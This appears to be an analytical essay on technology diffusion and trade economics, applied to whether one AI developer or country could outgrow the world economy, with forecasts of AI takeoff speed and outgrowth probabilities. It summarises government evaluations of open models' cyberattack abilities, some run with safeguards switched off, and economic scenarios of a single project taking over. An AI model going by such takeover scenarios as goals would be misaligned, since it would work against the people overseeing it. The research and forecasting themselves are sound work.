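Every follower eventually grows at the leader's rate, but countries that copy slowly stay further behind.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, gives a rough idea of c. It found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by 4% a year, and that the rate was three times as high for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. These findings are consistent with the widening gap that Comin and Mestieri report if followers catch up on each technology for a while but stop further behind the leaders on newer ones. New technologies also keep appearing, so a country's overall technology probably catches up more slowly than its use of any single technology.

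| Speed of copying (c) | Follower's final level if the leader grows at 2% | Follower's final level if the leader grows at 10% | Years to get halfway to that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 61% of the leader's | 8% | 17 |
| 2% a year | 37% | 0.7% | 35 |
| 1% a year | 14% | 0.005% | 69 |

When the leader's growth speeds up from 2% to 10% a year, all the followers eventually grow at 10% too. But by then a follower that copies at 4% a year has fallen from 61% of the leader's level to 8%. If the leader's technology doubled every year, the follower's would eventually double every year as well, but at about one thirty-millionth of the leader's level. The leader would have outgrown the world long before the follower's growth rate caught up.

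So the model supports Hanson's view only if copying speeds up along with invention. If c rises in proportion to g, the gap stays the same size. Hanson assumes the equivalent when he expects the lags between leaders and followers to shrink in proportion to doubling times. Measured lags have shortened since the eighteenth century, when growth at the frontier was much slower, which is some evidence for him. But they kept shortening through the twentieth century although American income per person grew at a steady rate, so faster growth can't be the only cause. Better transport and communications probably also contributed, but they won't necessarily improve again when a leader speeds up, and secrecy or export controls would lower c.

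### How trade slows a fast grower

Trade can keep countries growing at similar rates even if they never copy anything from each other. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models a world in which each country makes its own products and twice as many machines always produce twice as much. Without trade, each country would keep growing at its own rate, and one that grew even slightly faster than the others would eventually have a larger economy than the rest of the world combined.

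With trade, a country that expands faster than others has to find foreign buyers for its growing output. They will buy more only if it is cheaper, so the country's export prices fall relative to the prices of its imports. Economists call this ratio the terms of trade. Lower export prices make new factories less profitable, so investment slows. In the rest of the world the opposite happens, because demand for those countries' products has risen. In the model

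terms of trade = (n/y)^(1/(ε − 1))

where n is the number of products the country makes, y is its income relative to the world's, and ε measures how strongly foreign buyers respond to price. Acemoglu and Ventura use a value of 2.6 for ε. A country that doubles its income relative to the world, while making the same range of products, then has to accept export prices about 35% lower. If exports are 30% of its income, this reduces its growth by about three-quarters of a percentage point a year.

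That does little to slow a fast-growing country. With these values, the economy closes only 1.1% of the distance to its long-run position each year, so it takes about sixty years to get halfway, while Japan's postwar boom was over in forty.

The economist Peter Howitt had reached a similar result in 2000 by assuming that all countries build on the same leading technology. In both models, countries with better policies or higher saving become richer than others, but in the long run they don't grow faster.

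They can still become much richer. In Acemoglu and Ventura's equations, relative income depends on the return to saving raised to the power (ε − 1)/τ, where τ is the share of income that a country exports. With their parameter values, this power is about 5.3. If better institutions let people in one country buy 2.4 times as much machinery with the same savings as people elsewhere, its income would eventually rise roughly a hundredfold relative to the rest, enough to take it from 1% of world income to half. By the usual measure it would have outgrown the world, although it would then grow at the same rate as everyone else. Acemoglu and Ventura acknowledge that with these values the model exaggerates income differences between countries, and suggest that copying and ordinary diminishing returns also limit these differences.

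### The evidence on export prices

Acemoglu and Ventura tested the theory on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. Under the theory, faster growth should lower a country's terms of trade, but the correlation between the two was about zero. This does not rule out the theory, because a country can also grow by learning to make better products, which raises their price and could hide the effect.

To separate the two, Acemoglu and Ventura looked only at growth they could predict from a country's low starting income, given its schooling and life expectancy. They assumed that such countries were growing mainly by adding capital. Each extra percentage point of this growth went with a fall of 0.6 points in the terms of trade. In an earlier draft, the figure was 0.7.

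The standard error is 0.27, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1. Excluding the five oil exporters hardly changes the estimate, but it is then no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The method also assumes that a country's income in 1965 affected its later export prices only through growth. If the crops and minerals that poor countries sold fell in price for some other reason, the result would look the same. Acemoglu and Ventura say their evidence is preliminary and advise caution.

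Blattman and colleagues (2007) studied the terms of trade in an earlier period, from 1870 to 1939. If falling export prices discourage investment, foreign investors should have avoided countries whose terms of trade were getting worse. The researchers found no sign of this in British investment abroad between 1870 and 1913. British investors did avoid countries with unstable export prices. In poorer countries, one standard deviation more instability went with 33% to 58% less British capital. These results cover only British investment, but the first is evidence against an important step in the trade model, and the second suggests that fluctuations harm growth in more ways than the pooling formula includes.

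The brake on growth would disappear if a country's products were no different from everyone else's. A small country that exports wheat can sell twice as much without noticeably lowering the world price. The brake would also disappear if the country didn't trade, or if it added new products as fast as its income rose. South Korea, for example, moved from textiles and wigs to ships, cars and memory chips. Acemoglu and Ventura show that if labour remains scarce, the range of products can stay fixed as a country gets richer, because each new product takes workers to produce and wages rise with income.

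### The gap that opened after 1800

The West grew richer relative to the rest of the world despite copying and trade. Comin and Mestieri report that average income per person in their Western countries was 1.9 times as high as elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high in 2000. Incomes in the West therefore grew about 0.75 percentage points a year faster for 180 years.

The poorest countries can't have grown as fast as the United States between 1820 and 1990, even if the figures for 1820 are badly wrong. Lant Pritchett explained why in 1997. By 1990, output per worker in the United States was more than thirty times as high as in Mali or Uganda. On Maddison's estimates, American income per person in 1820 was about $1,250 in 1990 dollars. One-thirtieth of that is about $42, roughly a tenth of what Maddison considers bare subsistence. Nobody could have lived on so little, so the gap must have been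 much smaller in 1820.

The catch-up model can explain part of the divergence even if the speed of copying never changed. If a country is 42 years behind and the leader grows at 0.2% a year, as western Europe did before industry, it is only about 8% poorer than the leader. Once the leader grows at 2%, the same 42-year lag leaves it 57% poorer. When Comin and Mestieri simulate faster growth at the frontier from 1765 and keep everything else the same, the income gap roughly doubles by 2000. Income gaps could widen in a similar way in any future acceleration that began in one place.

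When the model also includes the actual changes in lags and in how intensively countries used technology, it reproduces about three-quarters of the divergence. Late arrival accounts for half of the gap that opened in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, technologies arrived sooner, which alone would have brought incomes closer together, but the gap kept widening because poorer countries used them less intensively.

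Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why. Their measure of intensity includes everything that keeps people from using a technology that has already arrived, such as bad roads, a lack of credit, high taxes or a powerful industry trying to keep out competitors. So copying can fail even when nobody is keeping the technology secret. Their simulated countries have almost the same growth rate by 2100, but this isn't evidence that real growth rates will converge, because the model assumes that lags and intensity have stopped changing, which guarantees equal growth in the end.

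Countries that have stayed poor are a more direct test. With a copying speed of 2%, a country at one-thirtieth of the leader's level should grow at almost 7% a year. Very few countries that poor have grown that fast for long, and some have become poorer. Income per person in the Democratic Republic of Congo is lower today than at independence in 1960. The model can fit such cases only if war or bad government reduces the speed of copying almost to zero, or destroys as much as people gain by learning. In that case, the model no longer limits how far a country can fall behind.

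Bad luck from year to year can't explain much of the West's lead. Even if a country's growth varied by ten percentage points a year, under the pooling formula this would directly lower its long-run growth by only half a percentage point. That loss could account for two-thirds of the West's lead only if rich countries avoided it entirely.

The trade model fits the record better after the Second World War than before it. Acemoglu and Ventura note that the spread of incomes between countries widened for about a century before 1960, but was about the same in 1990 as in 1960, and narrowed considerably among the rich countries. Trade collapsed after 1914 and did not regain its earlier level until the 1970s, which might help explain why the West's lead in growth rose from about 0.6 percentage points a year before 1913 to 0.9 afterwards. But incomes also diverged in the nineteenth century, when trade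 was expanding rapidly.

Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in 2021 that poor countries had begun to catch up, growing faster on average than rich ones since 2000. This was partly because poor countries were growing faster than before, and partly because rich countries had slowed down. In the catch-up model, followers end up closer to the leader when the leader grows more slowly. With a copying speed of 2%, a follower's final level rises from 37% of the leader's to 61% if the leader's growth drops from 2% to 1%.

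## Whether AI is loosening those ties

In the catch-up model, a leader that speeds up leaves its followers further behind unless they also copy faster. AI allows a fairly direct check of this, because the best models improve within months and evaluators give leaders and followers the same tests. In 2025 and 2026 the ability to build a strong model spread quickly, but computing power and the abilities that developers withhold spread much less.

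### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. The strongest models are closed, so the time open models take to match them is one measure of diffusion.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months, or 7 points.

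Estimates for single models are much rougher. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, so it could have been anywhere from about eight months behind the best closed models of the time to level with them.

The choice of tests matters too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model succeeds with probability

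p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about two months behind. On its own set, which included unpublished tests, CAISI found a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's model answered 90% of a well-known set of science questions correctly, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so lags measured on them are probably too short.

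Researchers have studied cyberattack skills most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

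Two later estimates cover general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and finds the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score.

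| Source and date | Abilities compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best US open model) |

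The estimates use different tests, so the table can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But it does show a lag of months, whereas the internet took six years on average to reach the countries that adopted it.

That comparison favors AI, though, because AI also improves much faster than earlier technologies did. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the leaders handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). World output now doubles in about 23 years, so a six-year lag is only about a quarter of a doubling. Relative to how fast the technology improves, AI may be spreading more slowly than the internet did, although task length and world output are very different measures.

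Mozilla also finds that the open models' task lengths double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the trends rest on few models, and Mozilla notes that the gap opens again with each round of closed releases.

The lead among closed models changes often. By Epoch's scores, it passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. Three of those four changes were by about a point or less, so the two companies are better described as level. By December, according to Raschka, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Bostrom's scenario requires one project to stay ahead for longer than its takeoff lasts, and these leads were all short compared with a slow takeoff.

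### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can copy a rival's AI model without access to its weights by putting millions of questions to it and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with all three, but its accusation shows how rivals can copy a closed model through the service its owner sells.

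Distillation can only pass on what the rival's model will answer. The Decoder suggests this limit may explain the weak cyber results of Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. If closed models refuse to help with attacks, their answers will contain few examples of how to carry out an attack for another model to train on.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest US models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the US models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, the US models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. But Kimi K3 did better than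 GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

A developer can therefore keep some abilities to itself while selling others. This is closer to what Yudkowsky imagined than one would guess from the general lag of three or four months. However, the developer earns no revenue from the abilities it withholds.

Open models now threaten that revenue directly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They also cost less. AISI calculated that one full run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral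 Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

### Chips are harder to copy

A company that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of that computing power, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are approximate.

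Part of the American lead is deliberate. In October 2022 the US government banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it later closed several loopholes. In December 2025 President Trump partly relaxed the controls, saying he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Davidson expects a bloc to extend these export controls if it tries to outgrow its rivals.

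The controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind in building models. The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one on Raschka's measure, though American companies keep their strongest models closed. Followers also seem to need much less computing power than leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a tenth of what it thinks OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computing power. Followers use less of it by adopting published methods and skipping experiments that the leader has shown to be dead ends.

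Computing power matters more once a model exists. If two countries have equally good AI workers and one has five times as many chips, it can run about five times as many workers. Measuring how far a country's models lag doesn't capture this difference. Its AI could be just three months behind and still do only a fifth as much work. Comin and Mestieri found the same split in older technologies between when a country got them and how much it used them.

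Few companies can pay for as much computing as the leaders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. These commitments also show how much Anthropic depends on other companies. Much of the money will go to chip makers and cloud companies that also supply its rivals, and several of these suppliers, including Nvidia and TSMC, bought shares in Anthropic when it went public in November 2026.

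### Research that AI does for its own developer

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company holds a model back for three months, rivals who appear four months behind are really seven months behind. Government reviews can lengthen the delay. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risks but apparently not open ones. Open models would then seem to catch up simply because closed models were released later.

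A private lead would matter most if the company used its unreleased models to build better ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. The plan is a version of Hanson's UberTool, the company that uses its tools to make better tools, except that Anthropic sells most of its tools instead of hiding them. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), more than half of the 500 largest US companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue in a year.

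So far the effect on research has been modest. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A doubling would be important but not decisive. If the leader's progress ran twice as fast and a follower stayed four months behind, the gap would grow from about 8 points on Epoch's index to about 16. Sixteen points is roughly what the best models gained between early 2025 and early 2026, and is far from the millionfold advantage that Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed. Followers also use AI for their research, including models they buy from the leaders, which would keep the gap smaller.

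### How fast the AI companies are growing

Revenue gives the clearest evidence that a small part of the economy can grow very fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. US companies have to include audited annual accounts in such filings, but figures for part of a year are normally unaudited.

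Growth then slowed. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion (also unaudited), after rising over 140% in the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the last quarter, while Anthropic warns investors that it could decline.

OpenAI is still a private company, and its figures come from unaudited reports to investors and anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. A run rate scales the revenue of a recent month, or even a day, up to a full year, and small choices in the calculation can change it a lot. In September, reports put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* corrected this to nearly $50 billion in October.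 Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

No well-known company of the internet era grew as fast as Anthropic at a comparable size.

| Company | Growth in the year after revenue of about $0.5 billion | Growth in the year after revenue of about $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.9-fold (from 2024) | About 11-fold (from 2025, if the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third) |
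| Google | 3.3-fold (from 2002) | 1.7-fold (from 2005) |
| Amazon | 2.7-fold (from 1998) | 1.3-fold (from 2003) |

If Anthropic kept growing tenfold each year, it would be as large as the rest of the world economy in a little over three years. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, and world product is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates. Revenue is therefore a little under 0.06% of the total, or about 1/1,770 of the rest. To catch up, it would have to grow 1,770-fold relative to the rest, and the natural logarithm of 1,770 is about 7.5. Tenfold annual growth is a continuous rate of 2.30. If the rest of the world grows at 3%, the time needed is 7.5/(2.30 − 0.03), or 3.3 years.

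| Yearly growth in revenue | Basis | Years until revenue equals half of world product |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | 3.3 |
| 4.7-fold | Anthropic's third quarter, repeated | 4.9 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI over the past year | 7 |
| 1.7-fold | Google after 2005 | 15 |
| 1.2-fold | A fast-growing mature company | 49 |

World product counts only value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, so revenue overstates a firm's contribution to it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 55% of its revenue. If it bought all of that from other companies, its value added was at most 45% of revenue. OpenAI's share was probably lower. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI lost about $1.09, on an adjusted basis, for every dollar of revenue.

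Starting from 45% of revenue would delay the crossing by only about four months at tenfold growth. Spending on computing is a much greater obstacle. At 55 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, revenue of $60 trillion would require $33 trillion of computing a year, about as much as the US economy produces. Chip makers, power companies and builders would have to grow almost as fast as Anthropic. This is Hanson's point about suppliers, and it implies that a company on this path would have to either wait for the rest of the economy to grow or make much of it grow faster.

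### How long companies keep growing

Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok studied the growth of listed American companies over nearly half a century in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003). Runs of fast profit growth were no more common than chance would produce. Sales growth was somewhat more persistent, but very few companies grew quickly for a decade. Pritchett and Summers found a similar regression to the mean in countries.

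Most companies don't last long enough to outgrow anything slowly. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within ten and a half years, and a company's age made little difference to its risk of disappearing, much as Van Valen claimed for species. But many disappeared because another company bought them, so their factories and staff often carried on under a different name.

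The largest companies by revenue today, Amazon and Walmart, each take in roughly $700 billion a year, or about 0.6% of world product, even before subtracting what they buy from other businesses. At tenfold growth, Anthropic would pass them within about a year and would then be larger than any company in the sample ever was. No company has grown beyond that size, so a base rate drawn from such companies provides little evidence about what happens there.

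Hanson asked what chance an investor would give UberTool, and a rough answer can be worked out from Anthropic's share price. Investors valued the company at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at $400 trillion, so a 1% chance of owning half of it would alone be worth $2 trillion. Investors who expected to collect on such an outcome therefore can't have thought it much more than 1% likely, even if they considered the ordinary business worthless. Other investors might have thought it more likely but doubted that shareholders would be paid, or that money would still mean much to them.

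### Growth in the countries that build AI

The United States is the obvious candidate for a country that AI is helping to outgrow the rest, but its economy is growing at 2.3%, below the world's 3.1%. AI does account for an unusually large part of US growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of the US economy but 92% of its growth in the first half of that year, and that without this investment the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

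That calculation leaves out imports. When an American company fills a data centre with servers from Taiwan, US investment rises, but statisticians subtract the imported servers when they work out US output. Producing the servers counts towards Taiwan's growth instead. Furman also noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

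Taiwan has gained the most in percentage terms. Its economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, the fastest in fifteen years, mainly because of exports of chips and AI servers. It produces about 1% of world output at comparable prices. If it grew five percentage points faster than the rest of the world each year, its share would rise from 1% to 1.05% in the first year and reach half in about 92 years. Its boom is an example of growth spreading through trade, since the demand comes largely from American companies and Taiwan developed none of the leading AI models.

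*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), an International Monetary Fund study by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In its industry-by-industry model of the world economy, a country's gain depends on how much of its work AI could affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and chips. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries but probably not close it.

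How much a two-to-one ratio changes shares of world output depends on how large the gains are. Suppose AI adds 6% to the output of advanced economies over ten years and 3% to everyone else's. It would then raise annual growth in advanced economies by about 0.3 percentage points more than in the rest of the world. Advanced economies are now growing well over a percentage point a year more slowly than emerging and developing economies, so AI gains of this size would only slow their loss of share.

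*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made the first countries to industrialise much richer than the others. It also compares countries by their investment in AI, the performance of their models and how widely people use them. The United States invests by far the most, but that money is spent before it produces gains, and foreign companies can buy American AI or download a Chinese model that is a few months older. The divergence after 1800 was also slow, with Western incomes growing only about 0.75 percentage points a year faster than incomes elsewhere.

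## What the record implies for forecasts

Hanson thinks it safest to expect the next acceleration in growth to be worldwide, because the longest-lasting growth was worldwide. But long-lasting worldwide growth can start in one place, as industrial growth did in Britain before it reached nearly every country. How long past growth lasted therefore doesn't settle where the next acceleration will begin, or how much of the gain the people who start it will keep.

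### Two sets of past cases

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguish an inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, which forecasts from how similar cases turned out. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson used changes from one growth mode to another as the similar cases. He warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next change as an exception, like those people had made for the dotcom economy. In the 2024 debate he pointed instead to the rise and fall of civilisations and species, which are mostly booms within a growth mode. Both comparisons are outside views, but they lead to very different forecasts.

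Suppose a boom succeeds if the place where it happens goes on to make up most of the world. None of the eight completed booms from classical Greece to South Korea succeeded. That doesn't make the chance of success zero. The rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the probability of each p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average value of p is

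1/(n + 2)

If s of n past booms succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With eight failures and no successes, that chance is 10%.

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik found more than 80 cases in which a country's growth in income per person rose by at least two percentage points and stayed at 3.5% or more for at least eight years. None of these countries came to produce most of the world's output. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next such country will do so is about 1 in 82, or 1.2%, which is lower than the estimate from the shorter list.

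Hardly any of those countries could have succeeded, though. A country with 1% of world output that grows two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world needs about 230 years to reach half of world output. Counting eight-year episodes adds failures that were almost certain in advance, and provides very little evidence about a part of the economy that doubles every year. Many of these countries were also copying the same techniques at the same time, so they are not 80 independent trials.

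Changes of growth mode are closer to what people expect from AI, but there have been very few of them. The new mode took over each time, so the uncertainty is about how much the starters kept, which depends on who counts as a starter.

| Cases | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| National growth accelerations | 0 of 80 | 1.2% |
| Completed booms, Greece to South Korea | 0 of 8 | 10% |
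| Farming and industry, counting one people or country as the starter | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Humans, farming and industry, on the same standard | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| The same three, counting the whole West as one starter | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| The same three, also counting all farmers as one starter | 3 of 3 | 80% |

The 60% figure also requires treating the West's temporary majority of world output as a success. Hanson sees a trend towards smaller gains in these cases, which would justify a figure below 25%. Three cases are too few to confirm or rule out a trend.

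### Winners that leave the list

A part that wins completely becomes "the world", so it disappears from lists of parts. How much this distorts a forecast depends on how many winners a historian would still recognise. If each part succeeds with probability p, and historians recognise a fraction v of the winners, the chance that any given case on their list is a failure is

(1 − p)/(1 − p + pv)

Suppose half of all parts succeed (p = 0.5). If historians recognise every winner, the chance of finding eight failures and no successes is 0.4%, so such a list would be strong evidence that p is below 0.5. If they recognise only a tenth of the winners, the chance is 47%, and the same list is weak evidence. If they recognise none, every list will consist of failures whatever p is.

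For modern countries, v is close to 1. Anyone would notice if a country with 1% of world output in 1800 now produced most of it, so the failure of such countries to do this is real evidence. The problem is much worse for species and early human lineages, because the people listing the cases are descended from the winners.

Selection has the opposite effect on the list of mode changes. Hanson's list contains only innovations that sped up the whole economy. If a promising new way of producing things had failed to do so, historians would probably remember it as another boom. The ironworks of Song China may be an example. A forecaster who compares AI only with farming and industry assumes that AI will be that important.

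### Mixing the two sets

Since nobody knows which set AI belongs to, a forecaster can give weight to both. Let w be the probability that AI starts a new growth mode. The chance that one country or firm outgrows the world is then

w × p_mode + (1 − w) × p_boom

where p_mode and p_boom are the chances of success in the two kinds of case. The table uses 1.2% for p_boom and three of the possible values for p_mode.

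| Probability that AI starts a new mode | p_mode = 25% | p_mode = 40% | p_mode = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 50% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| 100% | 25% | 40% | 60% |

In the middle column, mode changes contribute more to the forecast than booms do once w exceeds 3%. A long list of failed booms therefore can't justify a forecast near 1% unless the forecaster is already almost certain that AI is an ordinary boom.

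A recent bet, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), gives a rough idea of what w might be. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't. The bet is fair if the probability of such growth is 20%, and using 20% for w would make the forecast in the middle column 9%. But the bettors presumably hold views on either side of 20%, a new growth mode could start after 2033, and one year of such growth in one country would not prove that one had started.

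In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding argues for a lower weight. Long-range projections by economists mostly show growth declining, and many technologies are close to physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient. He also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that Intel had long been improving itself. Its faster chips ran better design software, which helped its engineers design still faster chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got bigger.

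Intel's history shows that a feedback loop is not enough to start a growth mode, but not what would happen without the human engineers, who Yudkowsky argues were the slowest part of the loop. Some of Vinding's other evidence is out of date. He wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, but companies have since used more than a hundred times as much.

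### What each position predicts

The positions differ on three things that people can measure.

| | World growth before any takeover | The leader's share of world output | How far followers lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Speeds up nearly everywhere, over about five years | Stays small | Less and less time as growth speeds up |
| Yudkowsky | Stays close to its usual rate | Negligible until the end | Even a short lag could be decisive |
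| Davidson | Keeps speeding up | Could pass half and eventually 99% | Stays long only if the leader blocks copying |
| Vinding | Keeps slowing | Firms remain a tiny part of the economy | No forecast |

Davidson's figures, from his Forethought essay, are for a leader that tries hard to stay ahead.

Hanson doesn't expect his prediction to come true soon. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he thinks human-level AI could take a century. He tracks the share of jobs that computers can do more cheaply than people, and he finds it quite plausible that people will still be better at some jobs in 2100.

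### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed a test of how abruptly AI will change the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of 19% a year for four years, about six times the present rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the leading defender of gradual change since Hanson, but notes that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

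AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to past world output. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. But output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. There was probably another doubling this abrupt between 10,000 and 4000 BC, after farming began. Most of the data come from De Long, and Hanson notes that De Long's figures before 10,000 BC rest on "forty year old speculations from a single source". The precedent is therefore shaky, but a fast takeoff still wouldn't clearly be unprecedented.

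Whether AI passes the test depends largely on how fast its output grows. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano supposes that AI can replace people completely, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year as AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. The table extends his example to other rates, with human output growing by 3% a year.

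| Yearly growth in AI output | AI's share of the total when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the total over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 33% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The boundary is a little above threefold growth. OpenAI's revenue recently tripled in a year, which puts it just below the boundary, while Anthropic's has been growing about tenfold, which puts it above. Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, and raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt jump.

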